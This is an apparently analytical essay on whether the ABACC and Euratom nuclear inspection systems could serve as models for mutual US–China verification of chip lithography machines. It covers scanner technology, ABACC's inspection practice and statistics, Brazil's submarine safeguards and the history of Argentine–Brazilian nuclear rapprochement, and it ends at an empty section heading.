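# ABACC and Euratom as models for US–China verification of lithography machines

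## What would a US–China lithography agreement check, and why look beyond the NPT?

ABACC and Euratom are nuclear inspection systems in which the inspected states also supply the inspectors. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, has sent inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants since 1992. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, applies one set of controls to civil nuclear material across its member states, including France, which has nuclear weapons. Both may hold lessons for how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with any agreement to limit lithography machines, which print the circuits of advanced chips.

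The US and China have held talks on AI but have no agreement on lithography machines. Researchers have published proposals for inspecting chip plants under a future AI treaty, and the most obvious nuclear model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). One proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), has the comparison in its title. The NPT is a poor fit for two states of equal standing, for reasons that have little to do with chips.

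### The machine and its makers

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and load it into a lithography machine, or scanner. The scanner shines light onto a patterned plate called a mask and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto one small area of the wafer, called a field. It then shifts the wafer and exposes the next field. Chemicals strip away part of the film, other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath, and the wafer goes back for its next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds.

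How fine a line the scanner can print depends mostly on the wavelength of its light. The standard formula is d = k × λ / NA, where d is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, so the smallest d they can reach in a single exposure is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light. Their smallest d is about 10 nanometres for standard machines, which have an NA of 0.33, and about 6 nanometres for the newest "High-NA" type, which has an NA of 0.55.

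EUV light is hard to make and handle. The light source converts the output of an extremely powerful laser into EUV (ASML, 2026). Air and glass absorb EUV, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors.

EUV and DUV machines overlap in what they can make. A chipmaker can split one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures to get finer features than a single exposure allows, though this adds steps and produces more defective chips. The Chinese firm SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips this way. An agreement that covered only EUV machines would therefore leave chipmakers a slower, more expensive way to make such chips.

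Very few companies make scanners. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the world's only commercial EUV machines, as CGTN (2026) noted in carrying a Reuters interview with an ASML executive. The newest machines cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). In DUV, ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan, and Chinese toolmakers are trying to catch up. There are also few buyers at the leading edge. According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

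Scanners look like a possible point of control over AI because a chip plant, or fab, cannot print advanced chips without them, and each scanner is a large object with a known maker and a serial number. Activity inside a data centre is much harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, whereas computations leave no physical trace. Counting scanners avoids that problem, but the same machine prints chips for telephones and chips for AI. A count therefore gives some indication of how much a country could make, but not of what the chips are for.

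### Safeguards in outline

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that an outside body uses to try to detect whether nuclear material has left its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide. A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the accounts on site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes them measuring material, comparing the building with its declared layout and leaving surveillance equipment behind. They also attach numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container between visits. The IAEA compares these results with the state's reports and any other information it has, such as satellite images or tips from other governments, and draws a conclusion about the state.

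A mismatch between the declaration and what inspectors find is an anomaly, which may or may not be a violation. If the IAEA's Board thinks a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

IAEA safeguards have a good record at declared sites and a weaker one elsewhere. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activity. But these safeguards were built around declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. The IAEA went on to investigate what proved to be undeclared plants in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main prompt. In Iraq, the agency was acting with exceptional powers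 after the Gulf War. States have since been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect site.

Verifying scanners would probably divide in much the same way. Checking the machines in a known fab against a list looks manageable. Showing that no unlisted machines exist is harder, and the nuclear experience suggests that an inspectorate could not do it without help from intelligence services.

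### Whom the NPT inspects

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The treaty lets them keep their weapons and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. Every other member must accept those safeguards and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

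Each of the five has instead made a voluntary offer, which lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect. The IAEA chooses which ones to inspect, in practice only a few, and the state may remove a facility from the list. The United States promised its offer in 1967, largely to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspection would handicap their nuclear industries. China's agreement took effect in 1989. Voluntary offers have given inspectors useful access to modern plants, but they cannot show that a state is keeping within a limit on weapons, because the treaty sets no numerical limit for the five.

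Applying this arrangement to lithography would put one side in the role of the non-nuclear state. That side would open its fabs to inspection, accept the interruptions and the risk to its trade secrets, and learn nothing about the other side's machines. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that. Both have the privileged status that the NPT gives nuclear-weapon states, and each would suspect that one-way inspection was meant to lock in its rival's lead.

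Voluntary offers from both the United States and China would treat the two sides equally, but they would verify very little, because each government would choose which fabs the other saw. The usual route for complaints, through the Security Council, would also work poorly, because both countries are permanent members and either could veto action on a finding against itself.

This is an inference from how great powers have bargained before, because there is no lithography negotiation to observe, but the earlier bargaining supports it fairly firmly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear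 Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### What researchers would check in a fab

The most detailed list of checks is in an appendix to Baker's paper. He imagines a treaty under which states tell an international organisation the locations of their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He then considers how a state might produce chips in secret, and matches checks to each method.

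The simplest way to cheat would be to declare the machines but under-report what they print. To detect this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring the fab's purchases of materials, and using Votkinsk-style perimeter monitoring, in which inspectors check what passes through the gates. A state might instead hide extra machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would then have to search for them, compare the building with its plans to find concealed rooms, and track sales from the few suppliers. If the whole fab were secret, verification would rely mainly on satellites and suppliers' sales records, with short-notice inspections to resolve suspicions about particular sites.

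Baker describes this system as hypothetical, not as a policy suggestion. He aims to show that methods with a track record in nuclear verification could be adapted, and he tentatively judges the result to be highly reliable. He is more cautious about examining the chip-making machines themselves to confirm how they are built. Doing so might be technically harder and more disruptive, and might raise stronger worries about secrets.

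What could inspectors conclude from a count alone? Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that the presence of EUV machines would show what kind of chips a plant can make, and that the number of scanners, or even the floor area, would put an upper bound on how many. A rough calculation shows how such a bound might work. Suppose a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and that each finished wafer needs 20 passes through it. Then the most it can support in a year is

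150 × 0.8 × 8,760 ÷ 20 ≈ 52,600 wafers.

The pass count and hourly rate here are illustrative. The 80% is the uptime that ASML's executive gave for its High-NA machines in the interview CGTN carried. The company hopes to reach 90% by the end of 2026, which would raise the ceiling on output by an eighth. Ars Technica reports that Samsung, TSMC and Intel have agreed on a technical change that could raise output on the new machines by 40%. Because the same number of scanners could produce more chips as the machines improve, an agreement that counted machines would have to recalculate the ceiling every few years or accept that it will rise.

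Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explicitly frame the problem as one of Washington and Beijing verifying each other. They propose that key plants in the chip supply chain register with a central verifier and that firms document each transfer of components. Fabs would also have human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. They count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, and they think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production for years, provided the monitoring is broad enough and no other way of making the chips becomes viable. They also assume a great deal of political will from the start, so their optimism is only about whether the checks would work if governments wanted them.

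The resistance might come from the companies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider a more demanding task, in which each side checks that the other has not tampered with the design of new chips. This would require extensive scrutiny of the leading chip designers and fabs, and they expect these companies to guard their secrets fiercely. Counting scanners would be less intrusive, but it would still put a rival's inspectors on the factory floor.

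These works give some idea of what inspectors might look for, but less idea of who the inspectors would work for. Harack and colleagues observe that some agreements require each state to prove its own compliance while checking the other's, and their main example of successful inspection is the INF Treaty. Baker's review of nuclear practice is based on the NPT, regional weapon-free zones, US–Soviet arms limitation and the test bans. Wasil and colleagues take their precedents for fab inspection from the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban regimes, and their main text mentions neither ABACC nor Euratom. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also mention neither, although a standing inspectorate serving just two states would be a notable exception to the pattern they found.

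### What the two nuclear systems have that the NPT lacks

ABACC and Euratom are worth a closer look because they put duties on every member. Argentina and Brazil have the same rights to inspect each other, and France's civil plants come under the same Euratom rules as Germany's. The inspectors also come from the member states, so each member takes part in inspections as well as being subject to them.

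Members of ABACC and Euratom can also build what those systems control. Argentina, Brazil and France each developed uranium enrichment themselves, so inspectors had to deal with states that could replace or duplicate a plant without buying it abroad. Lithography fits this pattern less closely. China makes some scanners and wants to make better ones. The United States supplies essential parts, including technology for the EUV light source, but the finished EUV machines come from the Netherlands, which would not be a party to a US–China agreement.

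## How does ABACC let Argentina and Brazil inspect each other?

Argentina and Brazil created ABACC in July 1991 by signing the Bilateral Agreement, a treaty on the exclusively peaceful use of nuclear energy. The treaty also set up the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), a single set of rules for checking nuclear material. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*, the SCCC covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. It therefore applies to the Brazilian navy's enrichment plants as well as to civilian ones.

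### Who runs ABACC and who inspects

A four-member Commission governs ABACC, and each country nominates two members. The Commission sets guidelines and supervises a Secretariat, which does the daily work from Rio de Janeiro. The Secretariat has twelve officers, six from each country, and eleven administrative and auxiliary staff. Its two most senior officers, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swap posts every year.

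The two governments fund ABACC equally and let it use their technical facilities. The agency's annual report gives inspection effort in inspector-days (one inspector working at a site for one day) but does not give a budget.

ABACC draws its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries. Each country nominates people, the Commission appoints them to a list, and the Secretariat calls them up for particular missions. In 2024 the list had 100 names, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and the Secretariat called on 55 of them. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, so no inspector checks their own employer's plant. Inspectors answer to the Secretariat during a mission and work at their usual jobs between missions.

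ABACC argues that inspectors from the nuclear industry are more effective. This is plausible, because people who handle uranium for a living know where it tends to collect in a plant and which records are easy to get wrong. They are also well placed to recognise useful trade secrets. This risk seems manageable between two fairly small, largely state-run nuclear sectors. It would be a bigger problem in chipmaking, where the people who know scanners best work for companies that compete with each other or sell to each other's competitors.

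Because ABACC borrows its inspectors, it has to train them constantly. Its Secretariat trained 51 inspectors in 2024 through four courses and two workshops. ABACC reports that ten new Argentine inspectors took its general safeguards course in October 2026.

### The IAEA's part

ABACC works alongside the IAEA. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which the IAEA lists as in force since 4 March 1994. Both countries accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards under the agreement, as the NPT requires. The IAEA's *An agreement by exchange of letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil* confirms that the agreement also satisfies Brazil's safeguards obligation under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean.

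ABACC and the IAEA both apply safeguards in Argentina and Brazil, so they coordinate their work. The preamble to ABACC's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* makes the SCCC the basis of the IAEA's safeguards and records the parties' desire to avoid "unnecessary duplication of activities". ABACC passes the countries' declarations on to the IAEA, and the two agencies plan inspections together and share equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. The agencies held 28 technical meetings that year, some with the national authorities. A Liaison Committee of all four parties also reviews the arrangement annually, and ABACC hosted the committee's latest meeting on 3 November 2026.

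ABACC and the IAEA share the inspection work, but each evaluates the evidence for itself, and the IAEA takes enough of its own measurements to test ABACC's findings. If Argentina and Brazil ever agreed to overlook each other's violations, they would still have to deceive the IAEA.

### An inspection of an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons typically use more than 90%. An enrichment plant raises the proportion by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) through rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, which separate it into an enriched stream, called the product, and a depleted stream, called the tails. Inspectors want to know whether any uranium has gone missing, whether the plant has enriched beyond the level it declared, and whether it has processed undeclared uranium.

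At the end of 2024, ABACC was verifying five enrichment facilities, two in Argentina and three in Brazil. It has approved separate inspection approaches for Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu, for a laboratory and a development plant at the Brazilian navy's Aramar site, and for the state company INB's plant at Resende.

**Declaration.** The operator submits the plant's design and keeps accounts for every batch of uranium. These accounts go to ABACC through the national authorities, and ABACC processed 579 such reports in 2024. The accounts have to obey some simple arithmetic, since centrifuges separate uranium without creating or destroying it:

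F = P + W and F × f = P × p + W × w

Here F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and f, p and w are the percentages of uranium-235 in each. Take an invented plant that declares 1,000 kilograms of product at 4%, with tails at 0.3% and natural feed at 0.711%. It must have used about

1,000 × (4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 9,000 kg

of feed, and produced about 8,000 kilograms of tails. If its records show that 10,000 kilograms of feed went in, someone has to explain the other 1,000.

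For a plant as a whole, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, which is opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. The result is rarely zero, because scales and detectors have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is bigger than those causes can explain.

ABACC expresses the total stock in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a first bomb. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The invented plant's 1,000 kilograms of product contain 40 kilograms of uranium-235, or about half a significant quantity. Argentina and Brazil together held 4,655 significant quantities in 2024, but much of that material would need further enrichment or chemical separation before it could be used in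 a bomb.

Some visits follow a schedule. The operator periodically takes stock of everything in the plant, and inspectors come to verify the count and make interim inspections between stocktakes. Other visits come at short notice or without warning. Surprise is particularly useful at an enrichment plant, because an operator who knew the date of every visit could rearrange the centrifuges to enrich uranium to a higher level, or run undeclared feed through them, and undo the changes before inspectors arrived.

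ABACC's inspectors normally arrive with the IAEA's and coordinate the work on site. At a Brazilian plant, ABACC's inspectors are Argentine. The two teams audit the plant's books together, using software that ABACC developed for the purpose. They also compare the building with its declared design, although Brazil screens the centrifuges at Resende from view.

**Measurements.** The inspectors then compare the books with the material. They count and weigh the cylinders of UF6, and hold radiation detectors against them to estimate the enrichment without opening the cylinders. In 2024 ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 non-destructive measurements like these across all types of facility.

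**Samples.** Inspectors have to send some material to a laboratory, which can measure it more precisely. UF6 is difficult to transport because it reacts with moisture in the air to form a corrosive, toxic acid. ABACC therefore developed the Cristallini method, in which alumina pellets absorb the gas and turn the sample into a solid. ABACC first used the method routinely in a 2024 inspection of an enrichment plant, and was still working towards the IAEA's approval for routine use.

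In 2024, inspectors took 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples, which laboratories search for tiny particles of uranium. Environmental samples are good at detecting when a plant has enriched uranium too far, because an operator can move the product out before the inspectors arrive, but it is very difficult to remove every particle.

**Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal the containers they have checked so that they don't have to measure everything again next time. ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024. Cameras record what happens between visits. If a camera fails, inspectors may not know what happened to the material in front of it and may have to repeat the measurements. At four nuclear power plants (Atucha I, Atucha II and Embalse in Argentina, and Angra 2 in Brazil), equipment sends headquarters a signal showing whether it is working, which gives technicians a chance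 to repair it before much data is lost.

The inspectors report to the Secretariat, not to their own government. The Secretariat compares their findings with the accounts and laboratory results, and must tell the Commission at once about any discrepancy. The Commission then informs the country concerned, which must correct the problem. Each year, the Commission also reports to both governments on how the system is working. For 2024, the Secretariat found no evidence that either country had failed to comply.

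Inspectors need to know the plants well, and the operators help to teach them. In December 2025, ABACC ran a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA (ABACC, 2025). INB and the navy's technology centre, both of which are subject to inspection, helped to run the course, and part of it took place at Resende.

### What happens after a serious breach

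Most discrepancies probably have ordinary causes, such as a wrongly copied weight or a badly calibrated scale. But if one country commits a serious breach, the Bilateral Agreement allows the other to terminate the agreement or suspend all or part of it. The country that does so must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

The treaty has no fines or graduated penalties, so a country that catches its neighbour cheating can respond by ending the inspections that exposed the cheating, but it would then know less than before. The threat of ending inspections still has some force, but only against a government that values its access to the other country's plants. If inspections ended, the cheating country would lose that access and have to worry about what its neighbour might do in those plants.

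The Commission is also not well suited to ruling on violations. Each country has two members, so neither can outvote the other, and it is hard to imagine a formal finding against a country if its own members opposed it. The IAEA fills part of this gap because it reaches its own conclusions and its Board can refer a case to the Security Council. If the United States and China copied ABACC without the IAEA's role, they could find discrepancies effectively but would have few ways to respond short of leaving the agreement.

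### Why the same rules produce unequal effort

The SCCC treats the two countries identically, but ABACC does not spend the same amount of time in each. ABACC reports these figures for 2024:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Laboratories, stores and other small categories | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| Inspections at stocktaking | 30 | 18 | 48 |
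| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Visits to verify design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Argentina had twice as many facilities as Brazil, but inspectors spent about two and a half times as long in Brazil. That is roughly 3 inspector-days per facility in Argentina and 15 in Brazil.

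This is partly because the two countries' facilities do different things. More than half of Argentina's are in the category that covers research and storage sites, where visits can be short. Brazil has more enrichment facilities, and it received 15 of the year's 17 unannounced inspections. Enrichment is the most likely reason, although the published table does not link these inspections to particular plants.

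The other part of the difference between the two countries comes from a single operation at Brazil's Angra 2 nuclear power plant. Between April and September 2024, the operator moved spent fuel from existing storage at the site to a new dry store. Spent fuel contains plutonium and is easiest to divert while it is being moved, so inspectors had to be there almost continuously. Argentina was also moving spent fuel into dry storage that year, at Atucha I. ABACC verified those transfers with an unattended monitoring system, but it could use such a system for only part of the work at Angra 2. Some of the difference therefore came from how much monitoring could be done without inspectors present.

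ABACC attributes most or all of the year's increase in inspection effort to the transfer at Angra 2, but it puts the increase at nearly 40% in one place and 60% in another. If the transfer accounted for the whole increase, it took about 155 to 205 inspector-days. Without it, Brazil's total would have been about 180 to 230 inspector-days, compared with Argentina's 156. This rough estimate suggests that in a more ordinary year Brazil would still get more inspection than Argentina, but by a much smaller margin.

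ABACC's website lists 119 inspections, 75 facilities and 98 inspectors for 2025. It does not break these totals down by country, so they do not show whether the gap narrowed.

Unequal inspection also takes more time from one country's inspectors. If Argentines did all of ABACC's work in Brazil, the 28 who took part averaged nearly 14 days each on site, while the 27 Brazilians averaged about 6 days in Argentina. So although Brazilian operators received more visits, Argentine employers gave up more of their specialists' time. Employers lost more time than these averages show, because ABACC also lists 1,212 inspector-days of "availability", which apparently include travel and other time away from the inspectors' normal jobs. This is more than double the time they spent inspecting.

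Neither government appears to treat the imbalance as unfair, probably because the rules base the amount of inspection on material and plants, not on countries. If Argentina built a third enrichment plant, it would be inspected more too. Requiring the same number of inspections on each side would have meant either too few visits to Brazil's enrichment plants or many pointless ones to Argentine storerooms, though such an agreement would be simpler to defend in public.

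### Nuclear fuel for a submarine

Brazil is designing a conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarine. Such submarines run on enriched uranium and spend long periods at sea, where inspectors cannot reach them, and navies keep their reactor designs secret.

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep the right to nuclear propulsion, and their Bilateral Agreement describes propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement therefore allows "special procedures" for nuclear material used for propulsion. Other countries' agreements treat this material differently. Article 14 of South Korea's agreement, for example, allows a temporary suspension of normal safeguards (Cho, *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*).

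Under Article 13, the state first declares that using the material for propulsion will not conflict with its other safeguards commitments, and that it will not use the material for weapons while the special procedures apply. It then negotiates an arrangement with the IAEA that sets, as far as possible, when the special procedures begin and end. The normal rules apply again as soon as the material goes back to another use. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material throughout, but it does not approve the military activity or see its classified details.

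The treaty does not specify how to confirm that the fuel is still in a reactor nobody may look into. IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the effort to find a way. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, and submitted a proposal in May 2022. Later that year, the IAEA visited the relevant sites and presented its own concept, adapted to protect sensitive information. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA then held four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024.

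Most of the visible progress concerns a prototype of the reactor, which Brazil is building on land. In 2024 the IAEA held a workshop for Brazilian designers and regulators on planning for safeguards during design, when changes are still easy to make. That September, Brazil supplied updated design information for the prototype, and the three parties tested a procedure for checking the building against its design without exposing secrets. In November 2025 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna noted that the technical talks had accelerated and that inspectors were regularly verifying the design (*IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント*, 2025).

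No country had concluded an arrangement of this kind by November 2026, and Brazil and Australia were still negotiating theirs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. When Brazil reaches one, the IAEA's Director General will send it to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", but it is unclear exactly what that means.

Governments disagree about how much say the Board should have before then. Cho reports that in November 2026 China objected to the IAEA settling South Korea's procedures through technical talks, and wanted the Board and all member states to decide. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. In its statement on Brazil, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna opposed any "parallel processes" that might expose the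 agency to political influence.

The US and China might also want special procedures for fabs that make military chips. Argentina and Brazil agreed in principle to such procedures in 1991, and leaving the details for later helped them to sign, but the details are still unsettled 35 years later. Brazil has had extra time because its submarine is so late. The US and China would need working procedures much sooner, because they would have fabs making military chips from the day an agreement began.

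The submarine is still at least a decade away. President Lula promised money for it on a visit to Aramar in August 2026, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행* reports a 2037 target for building it. Ekonomim's *Brezilya nükleer denizaltı projesini 2038 yılına erteledi* reports that the navy has delayed the launch to 2038 because of budget limits and trouble with the reactor's steam plant.

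## How did two rivals come to open their enrichment plants?

Argentina and Brazil took 25 years to get from a first proposal for nuclear cooperation, in 1967, to the first ABACC inspections, in 1992. In the 1970s both countries had military governments, and each country's armed forces had plans for a war against the other. From the end of that decade, both governments were secretly enriching uranium or trying to.

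The fullest account is *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), the transcript of a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro. Retired diplomats and nuclear officials from Argentina and Brazil answered historians' questions with declassified documents in front of them. The editors warn that the officials tended to remember cooperation as smoother than the documents show. The officials are therefore probably more reliable when they recall friction.

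### A quarrel over a river, 1967–79

Brazil proposed a nuclear agreement in September 1967. Argentina's atomic energy commission was sceptical at first but later supported the idea, which the Argentine foreign ministry blocked. The two sides tried and failed to draft an agreement at least four times before 1980.

The biggest obstacle was a dispute over water. Brazil and Paraguay were planning a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu on the Paraná River, 17 kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared the dam would reduce the flow to Corpus, a dam it wanted to build downstream.

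Engineers stayed in touch during the quarrel. A Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, visited Argentina's Atucha nuclear power station in 1973, and a delegation from Brazil's war college followed in 1974. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the inspection proposals based on archives in three countries, reports that the station's director argued for cooperation. The director said the two countries could learn from each other, because Argentina had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium and Brazil had chosen enriched uranium. Working together would also help to answer accusations that either country wanted a bomb. Such accusations were becoming more common, and India had tested a nuclear explosive weeks before the 1974 visit.

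Brazil's foreign minister passed these arguments on to President Geisel, who wrote on the memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled their pending issues, including Itaipu. The visits revealed little, because Atucha was a commercial power station that Argentina had ordered from Siemens, and neither country had yet started building the enrichment plants it would later hide.

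Outsiders were the first to suggest inspections. In 1974 West Germany hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors and the technology to make their fuel, and its negotiators proposed a regional inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom. Argentina and Brazil would be the first members, and other South American countries could join later. The German ambassador, Werner Ungerer, thought a local inspectorate would cost less and make sensitive technology easier to export. Brazil was not persuaded. In 1976 it signed a safeguards agreement with West Germany and the IAEA that covered the plants in the joint programme but left Brazil free to build other plants outside the programme.

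Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, next proposed that Argentina and Brazil both renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's nuclear facilities, without having to join the NPT. He put the idea to a Brazilian diplomat in Brasília on 23 August 1977, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, and repeated it two weeks later in a letter to Brazil's vice-president (1977).

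Brazil dismissed the plan as one individual's initiative, and the Carter administration was also sceptical. Argentina's foreign ministry liked it, partly because it might improve relations with Canada, a major nuclear supplier that had tightened its terms after the Indian test. *American seeds of ABACC* (Patti and Mallea, 2018) points out that Findley's two ideas later became the core of ABACC, but it is unclear how much the plan influenced the people who designed the agency 13 years later.

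Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the river dispute in October 1979. Their agreement set water levels and limits on construction so that both dams could go ahead. It removed the condition that Geisel had set five years earlier, though it disclosed nothing about any country's nuclear programme.

### Cooperation alongside secrecy, 1980–83

In May 1980, President Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Buenos Aires since 1935, and he signed the two countries' first nuclear cooperation agreement there. It provided for exchanges of information and materials. But neither country promised to give up a possible path to nuclear weapons, as Dunlap (2022) notes in *ABACC to the future*.

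Both countries also withheld their most sensitive work. Argentina authorised an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978. Brazil started what became known as its "parallel programme" in 1979. Its army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets, and some of these facilities were secret and outside safeguards.

In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain retook them. Brazil condemned the invasion but supported Argentina's claim to the islands, and its embassy in London represented Argentine interests until 1990. Military planners in Argentina and Brazil began to worry more about powers from outside the region. By 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015).

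Relations between Brazil and Argentina were improving faster than the two countries were learning about each other. In April 1982, Brazil's intelligence services concluded that they could not tell whether Argentina had the ability or the will to build a nuclear device.

Argentina's military government announced in November 1983, weeks before it left office, that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu. It had first told Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, by letter, and he replied with congratulations. The announcement disclosed that the plant existed but gave Brazil no way to check its purpose. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy looked at the area's electricity supply and concluded that it was too small to run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. His conclusion reassured Brazilian officials, but Brazil's nuclear establishment still responded to the announcement by working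 harder on enrichment, which it continued to keep secret.

### Civilian presidents and their militaries, 1983–86

Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's president in December 1983. The armed forces had just lost a war, and he put the leaders of the former junta on trial. The atomic energy commission had made nuclear policy and the foreign ministry had endorsed it, but from February 1984 the foreign ministry made the decisions. Alfonsín had only limited control over the army, and a faction of it rebelled three times in 1987 and 1988.

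Brazil's president had much less room to act. The Brazilian military had negotiated its departure from power, and Tancredo Neves, the civilian Congress chose as president, died before taking office. His vice-president, José Sarney, took over in 1985 without having won a popular vote. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat on Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that the army minister, General Leônidas Gonçalves, liked to describe himself as the guarantor of everything.

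Castro Neves also remembered a paper in which the air force minister proposed a nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the eve of the handover to civilians, to show what the military regime had achieved. In the same paper, the minister admitted that Brazil did not have the means. Castro Neves advised that the idea was madness, and Figueiredo dropped it.

This balance of power at home largely explains why Brazil kept retreating. In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, unofficially suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in its government and had to withdraw the idea. A year later, Argentina proposed a system of bilateral controls. Brazil answered that the subject was sensitive and needed more discussion at home.

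Brazilian diplomats also suspected that Argentina wanted the controls to make its own programme look respectable. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, later said they were right. Argentina wanted to reassure other countries without accepting comprehensive IAEA safeguards, he said, and an agreement with Brazil was the only way to do that.

Two events in 1985 could have ended the process. In September a newspaper reported that General Leônidas favoured building a bomb. In October Argentina learned that Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu, and it asked for an explanation. Castro Neves thought the air force had acted on its own initiative, possibly without orders from its commanders.

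Alfonsín knew about both incidents when he met Sarney at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985, but had decided not to raise them. He offered instead to visit the Itaipu dam, as a sign that the old dispute was over. The two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were exclusively peaceful. Argentina wanted the declaration to mention "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil refused, and the two sides settled on a joint working group.

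In August 1986, the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed that someone had drilled deep shafts at an air force site in the Serra do Cachimbo, apparently for a nuclear test. Brazil told Argentina in an unofficial note that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Ornstein recalled that the site did not look suitable for waste, but the Argentine government asked no further questions. According to Spektor, Brazil kept denying the site's real purpose until 1990. Argentina also revived the name SUDATOM in 1986, this time for a body that other Latin American countries could join, but that proposal went no further than the German one.

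### Visits, then rules, then an agency, 1987–94

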